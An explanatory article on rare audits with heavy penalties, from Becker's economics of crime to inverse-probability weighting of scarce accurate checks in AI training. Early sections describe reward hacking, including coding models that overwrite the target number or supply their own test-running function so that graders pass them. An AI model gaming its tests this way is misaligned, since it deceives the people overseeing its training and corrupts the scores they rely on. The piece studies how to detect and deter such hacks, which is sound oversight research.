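# Rare Checks with Large Penalties, and Heavily Weighted Rare Audits in AI Training

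## What do a rare heavy fine and a heavily weighted audit have in common?

In rare auditing with large penalties, an authority checks only a small share of the actions it oversees and punishes each violation it finds heavily enough to make up for the many it misses. Economists have studied this method since the late 1960s as a way to save on police, inspectors and tax auditors. Researchers who train AI systems have taken up a related practice. Judging a model's output accurately can cost far more than producing it, so they judge only a few outputs this way and may give those judgements a large weight. In both settings, the expected consequence is the probability of a check multiplied by the size of the consequence that follows, so a larger consequence can make up for less frequent checks.

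A tram network without ticket barriers is an example of the economic version. The fare is €3, and inspectors ride on some of the trams. Each inspection is an audit, meaning a costly, accurate check of only some actions. The audit probability, p, is the chance that a given ride has an inspector on it. If p is 0.2 and the penalty for having no ticket, F, is €20, riding without a ticket costs €4 per ride on average (0.2 × 20), which is more than the fare. This average, pF, is the expected penalty. If the operator then keeps one inspector in ten and raises the penalty to €200, the audit probability drops to 0.02 and the expected penalty is still €4, but the inspectors' wage bill falls by nine tenths. If passengers respond only to the average, they have as much reason to buy a ticket as before.

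The economist Gary Becker gave this trade-off its modern form in 1968. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace the subject to Montesquieu, Beccaria and Bentham in the eighteenth century, and credit Becker with treating the probability of detection as something the state chooses and pays for.

### A coding model and its tests

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how probable each possible output is. In reinforcement learning, the model produces a batch of outputs, a scoring program rates them, and the training process shifts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The gradient is the direction and size of that shift, and training makes a new estimate of it from each batch.

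Suppose the outputs are computer programs. At every step, the trainer runs a few automatic tests on each program and uses the result as the program's score. These tests are a cheap check, meaning a fallible score that is easy to compute and that every output receives. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes how a program can pass the tests and still fail on inputs they don't cover. Such a program scores as well as a correct one, so training makes it more probable too, and the average score can rise while the share of correct programs falls. Reward hacking is the usual name for output that passes the cheap check without doing the intended task.

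Some hacks are ordinary bugs that the tests missed, while others bypass the task altogether. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on two tasks that allow the second kind. One task is to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model learned to write a different target into its own solution file, so the test compared the expression with the wrong number. On the other task, a set of programming problems, the model wrote its own version of the function that runs the tests, and the grading program executed that version. About a quarter of the outputs were already hacks when the auditing experiments began.

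The measured error rate of a quick check depends on the standard it is compared with. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined code changes that three AI tools had produced for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original human fix had touched. When the researchers ran all of the developers' tests, 7.8% of the passing changes failed on average. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that the software's maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the passing changes. Those changes came from AI agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, which had no chance to revise their work after feedback, and a maintainer's approval is a stricter standard than any test suite. Still, the maintainers'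 more accurate judgement found problems in far more changes than the full tests did, and it took human time.

More results from the same routine check do not help. Moya and colleagues prove this for an idealised case in which the check never rejects a correct output. The complete record of a training run, including every prompt, output, score and gradient, would be identical whether all the passing outputs were right or some were wrong, because the scores would be the same. A monitor that uses only this record therefore cannot distinguish the two situations, and no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without also making correct outputs rarer.

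The missing information has to come from an audit. The trainer might pick one in five passing programs at random and run the full test suite on it, or have an engineer review it. If the audit finds a hack, the trainer replaces the good score with a bad one. Because four in five hacks go unaudited, the trainer also makes the bad score count for more than it would if every program were audited.

### Why accurate checks of AI output are scarce

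Training produces a lot of output. In Li and colleagues' experiments on small models, each training step used 256 programs. A run of 40 steps used 10,240 programs and took about two hours on one graphics processor. An engineer who spent ten minutes checking each program would need about 1,700 hours, which is most of a working year.

The shortage already existed in earlier work with simpler systems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment. They wrote that using human feedback directly for every score would be "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, their contractors compared pairs of video clips, each a second or two long. A separate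 neural network learned from these comparisons to predict which clip a person would prefer, and its predictions scored everything the agent did. Such a network is now called a reward model, and it is the most common cheap check where no automatic test exists. For an Atari game, 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of labour and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. At the same rate, comparisons covering all of the play would have cost more than $3,600.

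A trainer also can't collect the judgements once and reuse them indefinitely. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the beginning of training, their agent for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. The early comparisons had captured only part of what mattered, and the agent had since moved on to behaviour that nobody had judged. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an article on a website about mathematics and AI alignment, explains that one collection of labelled photographs can train many image classifiers, but ratings of a model's answers are specific to that model, and new ones are needed as training changes its answers. The article treats the expense of collecting these ratings as a constraint on which methods of oversight are practical.

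A larger AI model, or one that reasons for longer, can carry out the audits instead of a human. The amount of computing each model uses then limits how many outputs can be audited. Suppose the model in training uses one unit of computing per output and the overseer uses ten units per audit. Auditing a share p of the outputs adds an average of 10p units per output, so oversight uses less computing than the model itself only if p is below 0.1. At p = 0.02, the audits add a fifth to the computing the model uses.

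Li and colleagues made audits artificially scarce in their coding experiments. They ran their accurate check on every program for measurement, but limited how many of the results training could use. This let them count the hacks that the audits missed. They acknowledge that they therefore have not tested a case where the accurate check takes a lot of resources to run or makes mistakes.

### The same average, more widely spread

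The tram operator's fine and the trainer's weight are both amounts that grow as audits become rarer. Suppose that a payment of k/p occurs with probability p and that otherwise nothing happens. The payment may be a fine, or it may be a correction to a score. Its mean is

p × (k/p) = k,

whatever the value of p. What does change is the variance, the average squared distance of the payment from its mean. One way to compute it is to take the average of the squared payment and subtract the square of the mean. The squared payment is k²/p² with probability p and zero otherwise, so it averages k²/p, and

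variance = k²/p − k² = k²(1/p − 1).

With k = 1, the variance is 4 at an audit probability of 0.2 and 49 at 0.02. The table adds two more cases and the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the payment.

| Audit probability p | Payment 1/p | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1 | 19 | 4.4 |
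| 0.02 | 50 | 1 | 49 | 7 |

Making the event rarer, and the payment larger to match, keeps the average the same but makes the outcomes vary more. On the trams, where k is €4, the standard deviation of the loss on a single ride without a ticket is €8 with inspectors on one tram in five and €28 with inspectors on one in fifty. Over fifty such rides, the average loss is €200 under either policy. With inspectors on one tram in five, almost everybody who tries this pays close to €200, and the chance of meeting no inspector is about 1 in 70,000. With inspectors on one tram in fifty, about 36% of such passengers pay nothing, 37% pay €200, and the rest pay €400 or more.

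In training, k is the correction the trainer would make to a hack's score if every output were audited. In the arithmetic task of Li and colleagues, a program that passes the routine check scores 1.2, and a well-formed program that fails it scores 0.2. In one of their designs a hack should score −0.8, which is as far below an ordinary failure as a pass is above it, so k is −2. They audited 28% of passing programs, so the correction for a caught hack is −2 divided by 0.28, or about −7.1, which lowers its score to about −5.9. A hack that escapes the audit keeps its 1.2. The average is −0.8, as intended, but the standard deviation is about 3.2, more than three times the difference between a pass and an ordinary failure.

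Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, and they used it in sample surveys long before anyone trained a language model. It gives an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average, even if any single value is far off. Under some conditions, the gradient that training computes from such scores is unbiased too. The spread in individual values remains, however. On the trams it means that a passenger may gain or lose money by luck, while in training it adds noise to the gradient, so the parameters may move a long way in a direction that depends largely on which outputs the trainer happened to audit.

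In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that held the average fine constant. They audited a random share of a model's outputs and fined each audited output in proportion to how far its proxy score exceeded an accurate score, beyond a set tolerance. They paired audit probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.2 with fines of 50, 20 and 5 per unit of excess, so the expected fine per unit was always 1, as in the lower three rows of the table. An audit also replaced the output's proxy score with the accurate one before any fine. This happened ten times as often at p = 0.2 as at p = 0.02, with no extra weight to compensate, so the same output had a slightly different average score in each setting even though its average fine was the same.

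## Why should a rare check with a large penalty deter as well as a frequent one?

Wang, Du and colleagues cut the audit probability from 0.2 to 0.02 while keeping the expected fine the same. If only the expected fine matters, 0.02 is the best of these probabilities, because it deters as well as 0.2 with a tenth of the audits. An even lower probability would be better still, a conclusion that economists took almost two centuries to reach.

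### From Bentham to Becker

Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, argued that a punishment must outweigh the offender's profit to do any good. Because punishment is usually less certain than the profit, his seventh rule for fitting punishments to offences is that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain. For habitual offences such as counterfeiting, he added that the punishment should also cover the profit from earlier undetected offences. If a counterfeiter makes €10 on each batch of coins and the authorities catch one batch in twenty, a fine below €200 leaves counterfeiting profitable.

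Another of Bentham's rules forbids any punishment beyond what the rest require, so he was not arguing for harshness. Draper (2009) argues in *Punishment, Proportionality, and the Economic Analysis of Crime* that Bentham's main concern was to reduce the pain that punishment inflicts. Draper also finds in Thomas Hobbes, who wrote a century earlier, the idea that punishment must exceed the profit from the crime.

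Bentham's rule sets the size of a punishment when the chance of catching the offender is fixed. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of his 1968 article, lets the state choose that chance as well. He looks for the policy that minimizes the sum of the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. If offenders respond only to the probability of punishment times its size, the state can halve the probability and double the punishment without changing the number of offences, the harm they do, or the total amount of punishment. It then spends less on police and courts, which took more than $3 billion in the United States in 1965.

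The state can repeat this step as often as it likes. Becker therefore concluded that it would do best by "lowering p arbitrarily close to zero and raising f sufficiently high", where f is the penalty. He presented this as a special case and doubted that real offenders fitted it, because studies of American crime suggested to him that they liked risk. He also did not formally consider an upper limit on fines. In their 2005 survey, Polinsky and Shavell date the next development to 1979, when they and two other economists pointed out that Becker's argument makes the best fine the largest one possible.

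### The cheapest way to get compliance

Take a person who can gain g by breaking a rule. An audit catches the violation with probability p, and the violator then loses F, which includes any part of the gain that the authority takes back. On average, breaking the rule is worth g − pF. A risk-neutral person, meaning one who cares only about the average, has no reason to break the rule if

pF ≥ g.

Now let each audit cost c. Auditing people with probability p costs pc per person on average. The authority gains nothing by auditing more than the condition requires, so it sets p = g/F, and its cost per person is

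pc = cg/F.

Since g and c are fixed, doubling the penalty F halves the cost, so the cheapest policy uses the largest penalty available. If penalties have no upper limit, there is no cheapest policy, because raising F always brings the cost closer to zero without reaching it.

With a gain of €100 and a cost of €50 per audit, the figures are as follows.

| Penalty F | Audit probability p = g/F | Expected penalty pF | Audit cost per person |
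|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 100% | €100 | €50 |
| €1,000 | 10% | €100 | €5 |
| €10,000 | 1% | €100 | €0.50 |
| €100,000 | 0.1% | €100 | €0.05 |

For a million people, auditing costs €50 million in the top row and €50,000 in the bottom row. Everybody complies in every row, so nobody pays the fine.

Raising the penalty from €100 to €1,000, ten times the gain, saves €45 per person, or 90% of the audit costs. Raising it further to €100,000 saves only another €4.95, so the extreme policies that made the argument famous add little to the saving.

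In practice, people gain different amounts from the same violation. An expected penalty of pF deters everyone who would gain no more than pF, so the authority can still audit less often if it raises the penalty enough to keep pF constant. Economists often set pF equal to the harm the violation does, so the fine equals the harm divided by p. A firm that saves money by dumping waste would then dump it only if the saving exceeded the harm to everyone else.

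### Fines and prison terms

When an offender pays a €1,000 fine, the government receives €1,000. Economists therefore treat a fine as a transfer, which costs society only the expense of collecting it. When an offender goes to prison, he loses earnings and freedom that nobody else receives, and taxpayers also pay for guards and buildings. Becker expressed this difference with a multiplier, b, which converts the offender's loss into society's loss. It is about zero for fines and more than one for prison.

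If the burden of a sentence is proportional to its length, rare and severe punishment costs no more in prison spending than frequent and mild punishment. Suppose that 1,000 people offend despite the threat. A one-in-ten chance of a one-year sentence leads to about 100 years of imprisonment in total, and so does a one-in-a-hundred chance of a ten-year sentence. With the rarer, longer sentences, the state spends the same on prison and less on catching people, so the 2005 survey still recommends the longest possible sentence for risk-neutral offenders.

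Prison does change which penalty the state should use first. Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, show that the state should raise the fine to its limit before it adds any prison time. If the fine is below its limit, the state can raise it and shorten the sentence, which saves money on prisons without changing the offender's expected loss. Prison also affects how much deterrence the state should aim for. A longer expected sentence deters some people, which lowers prison costs, but the remaining offenders spend longer in prison, which raises them. Depending on which effect is larger, the best policy may deter fewer or more people than it would if the state weighed only offenders' gains against the harm they cause.

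Even fines cost money to impose. In *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, Polinsky and Shavell (1990) consider a firm that does $10,000 of harm by polluting a lake, has a 50% chance of getting caught, and costs the state $3,000 to fine. The best fine is $10,000 divided by 0.5, plus $3,000, or $23,000. It excludes the cost of testing the lake for pollution, because that cost is the same however many firms pollute. If larger fines are harder to collect, for instance because offenders hide their assets, the best fine is lower.

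In AI training, a penalty is a number that the scoring program assigns. Assigning a larger number takes no extra work, so in this respect the penalty resembles a fine more than a prison term.

### Kolm's tax evaders

Kolm (1973) applied Becker's argument to taxes in *A note on optimum tax evasion*. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011) recall in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory* that he summarized the argument as "hang offenders with probability zero".

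Dhami and al-Nowaihi also describe a widely used model of tax evasion, from a 1972 paper by Allingham and Sandmo, which shows how the trade-off works with money. A taxpayer who hides some income keeps the tax due on it. If an audit finds the income, the taxpayer pays the tax after all, plus a surcharge of δ times the tax. The total loss is 1 + δ times the gain, so a risk-neutral taxpayer declares the income if

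p(1 + δ) ≥ 1.

The share of returns the authority has to audit depends only on the rate of the surcharge, not on the amount of tax. If the surcharge equals the tax, the authority has to audit half of all returns. A surcharge of nine times the tax reduces that share to 10%, and a surcharge of 99 times the tax reduces it to 1%.

Kolm's phrase describes a limit. A punishment that is infinitely bad for the offender deters at any probability above zero, but even hanging deters nobody if its probability is exactly zero.

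### Mirrlees and unlikely results

In Becker's argument, an audit reveals what the person did. But an employer often sees only a result, which depends on luck as well as effort, so a hard-working employee may still get a bad result. The economist James Mirrlees studied this problem in a paper written in 1975 and published in 1999. His solution reduces the risk to people who have done nothing wrong, and it works even if they dislike risk. It does not save on audits, since the employer sees every result.

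Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), explains the idea with a simple case. Suppose output equals effort plus luck, and luck adds between 0 and 1. A worker whose effort is 5 can never produce less than 5. Any lower output proves that the worker shirked, so the employer can punish it as harshly as necessary without harming a diligent worker.

Mirrlees assumed instead that luck follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, which has no lowest value. Even a diligent worker can then have any result, however bad. But very bad results are far more likely from a shirker, so the employer can punish only those results.

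Suppose luck has a standard deviation of 1, and shirking lowers average output by 1 but saves the worker effort worth 100. The employer pays a fixed wage but penalizes the worker if output falls below a cutoff. The smallest penalty that deters shirking is 100 divided by the amount that shirking raises the worker's chance of being penalized. The table gives penalties in utility, meaning how bad they are for the worker, so they already account for any dislike of risk.

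| Cutoff, in standard deviations below a diligent worker's average | Chance of penalty if diligent | Chance of penalty if shirking | Penalty needed | Average loss to a diligent worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 50% | 293 | 46 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 736 | 17 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 4,670 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 75,900 | 2.4 |

As the cutoff becomes more lenient, the penalty grows enormously, but the diligent worker's average loss shrinks. The employer must offer enough pay to make up for this loss, or the worker will not take the job. Mirrlees proved that the employer can get as close as it likes to the outcome it would have if it could observe effort directly and pay a fixed wage for it, though it can never reach that outcome exactly.

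The result holds only if penalties can grow without limit, so there must be no floor on how badly off the worker can be. It also requires that a bad enough outcome be arbitrarily strong evidence of shirking. A shirker is about 3 times as likely as a diligent worker to fall below the first cutoff in the table, and about 43 times as likely to fall below the last. With a normal distribution, this ratio rises without bound as the cutoff becomes more lenient. If instead the chance of bad luck shrinks only exponentially with its size, the ratio can stop at a fixed value such as 2.7. The diligent worker's average loss then stays at about 58, however lenient the cutoff.

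Holmström calls the example "extremely unrealistic", partly because real workers learn how they are doing before the period ends. A salesperson who has reached the month's target may hold back further sales for the next month, and so may one who can no longer reach it. Similarly, an employee safely above a lenient cutoff could stop working.

### What the argument assumes

Becker's version, with its fine of €100,000 and its audits of one person in a thousand, depends on six assumptions.

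1. **The penalty has no upper limit.** The authority must be able to collect €100,000 from somebody who stood to gain €100, whatever that person's wealth.
2. **People are risk-neutral.** They treat a 0.1% chance of losing €100,000 exactly like a certain loss of €100.
3. **Audits are accurate.** Each one detects any violation and never condemns a person who complied. If audits missed half of the violations they examined, the authority would need twice as many.
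4. **People know p and F.** Someone who believes that the audit probability is 0.05% rather than 0.1% expects to lose only €50, and breaks the rule.
5. **The threat is credible.** The authority must actually impose the penalty when it finds a violation. Becker himself warned that judges or juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very high.
6. **Nobody can avoid detection.** In their 1990 paper, Polinsky and Shavell expect people to work harder at escaping notice as fines rise, which would lower p.

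## What happens when the penalty has a ceiling?

No court can collect €100,000 from somebody who owns €500, and once penalties have a limit, the savings from rarer audits soon stop. Let W be the most that a violator can lose. The expected penalty is then at most pW, so deterring a person who would gain g requires

p ≥ g/W.

If breaking the rule gains a person €100 (g) and the fine cannot exceed €500 (W), the authority must audit at least 20% of people. At €50 per audit, this costs €10 per person, compared with five cents when the fine could be €100,000. Someone who would gain more than €500 breaks the rule even if everyone is audited, because the fine is smaller than the gain.

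The ceiling is higher if the authority can also seize the gain. A person with €500 in savings who gains €100 in cash can then lose €600, so an audit probability of one in six is enough. But many gains are impossible to take back. In their 2005 survey, Polinsky and Shavell give the example of someone who eats food from a cabin in the wilderness.

Besides wealth, legal maximums and political resistance can also limit penalties, according to Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*. Heyes quotes the economist Winston Harrington's remark that severe but rarely used penalties "might seem capricious and unfair". Many American states cap fines for environmental violations, for example at $5,000 a day, according to Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. In AI training, some optimisers limit how much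 one large penalty can change the model.

Even with a ceiling, the authority should use the largest fine available, but the ceiling affects how much deterrence is worth its cost. Suppose a violation does €100 of harm and W is €500, so the expected fine equals the harm at p = 20%. In their 1984 article, Polinsky and Shavell show that the authority should audit somewhat less than this. If it lowers p slightly, the extra violators each gain almost €100, which nearly offsets the harm they do, and the authority saves money on audits. This reasoning counts violators' gains as benefits to society, which is easier to accept for a factory's savings than for what a thief steals.

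### Shavell's judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a person "judgment proof" if he cannot pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses how this affects people who might cause accidents. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, even if the risk outweighs the benefit. Once it has built the plant, it may also spend too little on safety.

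Suppose a firm with $30,000 has a 2% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, and a $500 safety device would reduce the chance to 1%. The device prevents $1,000 of harm on average, so it is worth buying. But if the firm is liable for every accident it causes, it can lose at most $30,000, so the device saves it only $300 on average (1% of $30,000) and the firm doesn't buy it.

The result changes if the firm is liable only when it has failed to install the device. Installing the device then removes the whole expected loss of $600 (2% of $30,000), which is more than the device's price. Shavell proves more generally that people start taking proper care at a lower level of wealth when it removes all liability than when it only makes liability less likely. An accurate audit has the same advantage, because it doesn't penalize people who comply.

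An insurer could pay the full $100,000, but people with few assets often prefer to go without insurance because seven tenths of the premium would cover the $70,000 they would never have paid anyway. If the state makes insurance compulsory, the result depends on whether insurers can verify precautions. Insurers that can will charge careful customers less, which restores the incentive to take care. Otherwise, customers have less reason to be careful than they had without insurance, because even their own $30,000 is now safe.

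The state can also admit only people with enough assets to pay, but this keeps out some who should be allowed to take part. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that might do several million dollars of damage but does about $100,000 on average. A requirement to hold $2 million would exclude owners who could easily pay for the average damage. Shavell (2005) returns to both policies in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* and finds the same drawbacks.

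Another remedy is to extend liability to somebody richer, such as a parent company that can control what the firm does. Companies have an incentive to shift liability to somebody poorer instead, and Heyes cites evidence from the United States that large corporations put their most hazardous activities into subsidiaries with few assets. The violator therefore partly chooses W, and it has more reason to keep W small when it expects larger fines.

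### When dismissal is the worst punishment

Employers face a low ceiling on penalties because they usually cannot fine their workers. If dismissal is the only punishment, a worker can lose no more than the surplus, R, which is the difference in value between this job and his next best alternative. A worker who could immediately find an equally good job has an R of zero, so no amount of auditing will deter him from shirking.

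The employer can create a surplus by paying more than the worker could get elsewhere. Let e be the cost to the worker of doing the job properly, in money. Shirking saves e but leads to the loss of R with probability p, so the worker does the job properly if

pR ≥ e.

The smallest surplus that works is R = e/p. If each audit costs c, the employer's total cost per worker is

pc + e/p.

As audits become rarer, the first term falls but the second rises. The slope of the total is c − e/p², which is zero at

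p = √(e/c),

provided that e is smaller than c. With e = 10 and c = 1,000, the best audit probability is 10%.

| Audit probability p | Cost of audits pc | Surplus e/p | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 5% | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 20% | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |

Auditing 1% of the work costs as much as auditing all of it, and five times as much as auditing 10%. Becker's authority never had this problem, because a fine that deters everyone never has to be paid. The employer has to pay the surplus to all its workers, including those who never shirk, so the cheapest policy lies between the extremes. If audits become four times as expensive, the best audit probability only halves.

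### Unemployment as a penalty

The table covers one employer and treats the surplus as a single payment. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, consider what happens when every employer has the same problem. If everyone who wants a job can find one at the going wage, a dismissed worker loses nothing, so each employer tries to pay more than the others. They cannot all succeed, but their attempts raise wages, and employers hire fewer people at higher wages. Some workers end up unemployed, and dismissal then hurts because a dismissed worker has to wait for another job. Shapiro and Stiglitz conclude that some unemployment is unavoidable as long as employers cannot monitor effort perfectly.

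The lecture notes by Acemoglu (2024), in *Efficiency Wages*, give the lowest wage w that prevents shirking:

w ≥ z + e + (r + b/u) × e/q.

Here z is what an unemployed person receives, r is the interest rate, b is the rate at which jobs end for reasons other than shirking, u is the unemployment rate and q is the rate at which employers detect shirking. (The notes write b/u in terms of the numbers of workers and jobs.) The last factor, e/q, is the surplus from the simpler model. Multiplying it by the bracket converts this surplus from a single amount into a regular addition to the wage.

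If the monthly rates are 1% for r, 2% for b and 10% for q, and e is 10, the surplus is 100. The wage must then include an extra 41 a month at 5% unemployment but only 21 at 10%, because higher unemployment means a longer wait for the next job, which makes dismissal worse. If employers detected shirking a tenth as often, both amounts would be ten times as large.

A worker could instead deposit money with the employer and forfeit it if an audit found shirking. Such a bond would raise the ceiling, but few new workers have the savings for one. Employers could also hold back pay until later in a career, but recent recruits would still have little to lose. Akerlof and Katz study employment without bonds and find that, in a variety of simple cases, paying extra wages is cheaper than tolerating shirking early on.

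Real employers do not rely on rare audits and huge penalties. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) examines why firms spend so much on detecting theft and other misconduct when simple economic theory implies that they should monitor very little. According to the paper, the most plausible reasons are legal limits on penalties in employment contracts and the damage that harsh punishment does to morale. Both reasons are also consistent with firms paying extra wages.

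The formula R = e/p assumes that every worker would shirk if they gained from it. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues tested this in a working business by varying how often the employer monitored its staff. A significant fraction of the employees behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but many others did not respond to the monitoring rate at all. How employees responded was related to how well they thought the employer treated them in general. An employer that could identify the employees who don't respond to monitoring would not need to pay them a surplus to keep them honest.

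### Small offences and large ones

A ceiling also makes it harder to punish serious violations more than trivial ones. If the authority audits so rarely that it needs the maximum penalty for small offences, it cannot raise the penalty for large ones. Stigler (1974) observes in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that a thief who loses a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Such a penalty lacks marginal deterrence, the economists' term for the extra discouragement that keeps an offender from doing something worse.

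Suppose that a person can steal either €200 or €300, that p is 20%, and that both thefts carry the maximum penalty of €500. Each has an expected penalty of €100, so the larger theft is worth €200 on average and the smaller one €100. To remove the advantage of the larger theft, the authority needs

p × (difference in penalties) ≥ difference in gains.

The gains differ by €100, so at p = 20% the penalties must differ by €500, and the smaller theft would have to go unpunished. At p = 40% the authority could fine the smaller theft €250 and the larger one €500, which would make each theft worth €100 on average. Rarer audits therefore limit how far penalties can be graded by offence, even where they still deter some offences.

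The same issue arises with pollution. Heyes explains that the overall level of the penalty affects whether a firm exceeds a limit, but once the firm has decided to exceed it, how much it emits depends only on how fast the penalty rises with the excess. Under a flat fine, a firm that is slightly over the limit has no reason to stop there. In AI training, a score with a fixed minimum would create a similar problem if a harmless hack and a destructive one both received that minimum.

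Repeated small offences carry a higher risk of conviction than one large offence, which strengthens the incentive to commit large ones. If each theft has a 5% chance of leading to a conviction, ten thefts carry a 40% chance of at least one. A single theft of ten times the amount carries a 5% chance. Stigler concludes that criminals have a strong reason to attempt very large sums very rarely, unless the authorities respond to the size of the crime. His solution is to increase both the audit probability and the penalty with the size of the crime, since police can pursue a large crime more persistently than a small one. When the penalty is already at its maximum, only the audit probability can still increase.

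### Auditing past violators more often

Harrington proposed a different use of the audit probability in 1988, to explain why many firms obeyed environmental rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. In his scheme, the regulator divides firms into an ordinary group, which it rarely inspects, and a target group, which it inspects more often and fines more heavily. A firm caught violating the rules in the ordinary group moves to the target group, and can return only after an inspection finds that it is complying. A violator in the ordinary group therefore risks stricter treatment later as well as the immediate fine.

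Cason and Gangadharan tested the idea with 114 students, who played the part of regulated firms. The experiment used the following figures.

| | Ordinary group | Target group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection per round | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine | 10 | 150 |

In one version, complying cost 200 per round, more than the expected fine in either group. If the rounds were independent, a firm should always violate. But each round had a 90% chance of leading to another, and a firm in the target group that passed an inspection had a 90% chance of being released from that group.

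A firm in the target group that always violates can never leave. It pays 150 per round for an average of ten rounds, or 1,500. A firm that complies in the target group and violates in the ordinary group pays about 877 on average. Complying costs 50 more per round than the expected fine, but it brings a 45% chance of release, worth about 112. If the chance of release after passing an inspection is only 10%, this benefit is too small, and the firm does better by violating in both groups.

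The students responded in the predicted direction, but much less sharply. In the target group, 37% of choices were violations when release was likely and 49% when it was unlikely, whereas the theory predicts 0% and 100%. Among students who had already played several versions of the game, the figures were 29% and 47%. Most choices in the target group were therefore to pay 200 to comply, even though the expected fine was only 150. In the ordinary group, however, 89% of choices were violations when release was likely, close to the predicted 100%.

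The scheme thus gets some firms to comply by letting others off lightly. Garvie and Keeler (1994), in *Incomplete enforcement with endogenous regulatory choice*, note that Harrington's own design imposes no fine for a first offence, so that moving to the target group makes as much difference as possible. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, shows that using two groups doesn't help if the regulator wants every firm to comply all the time. A firm that always complies never enters the target group, so the threat of it adds no incentive, and the expected fine in the ordinary group must be at least as large as the full cost of compliance.

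Friesen finds a scheme that achieves partial compliance with fewer inspections than Harrington's. The regulator moves firms into the target group at random, inspects only firms in that group, and releases a firm only when an inspection shows that it is complying. This scheme is impossible if the regulator wants very high compliance or if complying is too expensive relative to the largest fine. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, adds that Harrington's results depend heavily on all firms being alike and on the regulator knowing their compliance costs.

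Evidence from American pollution regulation suggests that escalation matters in practice. Regulators inspect and fine a plant more heavily once they have classed it as a high-priority violator. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) uses a statistical model of how plants decide whether to invest in cleaner equipment under this system. It estimates that without escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher for the same fines, or fines would have to be 519% higher to keep the damage the same. Both figures are model estimates, since the system has not been abolished and the actual effect has not been observed.

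Auditing past behavior can also help. Cason and Gangadharan describe an earlier tax experiment in which people caught cheating had either their past or their future returns audited. Auditing past returns produced more compliance. When only future returns were at risk, people could cheat until they were caught, then report honestly until the extra audits ended. A legal maximum on the fine for each return also matters less when past returns are at risk, because one audit can lead to several fines. Auditing the past does not help if the offender has no money left or the evidence has disappeared, as it often does with pollution.

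### Double or nothing

Companies that train AI systems often pay people online to label data, for example to decide whether a photograph shows the Golden Gate Bridge. The platforms do not let customers fine these workers, so the harshest penalty is to pay them nothing. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a payment rule that works within this limit. The customer hides a few questions with known answers among the others and bases the whole payment on them. Workers may skip any question, and the rule encourages them to answer only when they are confident enough.

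Let G be the number of hidden questions, M the largest payment, and T the confidence above which the customer wants an answer. The payment is

M × T^G × (1/T)^C if no hidden answer is wrong, and 0 otherwise,

where C is the number of hidden questions that the worker answers correctly. With M = 80 cents, G = 3 and T = ½, the payment starts at 10 cents and doubles with every correct answer to a hidden question. A skipped question leaves it unchanged, while a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

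Workers should follow the threshold because answering below it lowers their expected payment. Suppose a worker thinks an answer has a chance s of being right. If the question is one of the hidden ones, answering multiplies the expected payment by s/T, which is more than 1 only if s is greater than T. When T is 0.5, a worker who is 40% sure would multiply the payment by 0.8 on average, and does better to skip.

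The usual alternative is to pay separately for each hidden question. With the same budget, each correct answer would earn 26.7 cents, so an otherwise perfect worker would lose 26.7 cents for one mistake. Double or nothing triples that loss to 80 cents, although the customer still pays at most 80 cents and never takes money from anyone. As with the extra wages and the ordinary group of firms, the penalty is losing something the worker would otherwise have received.

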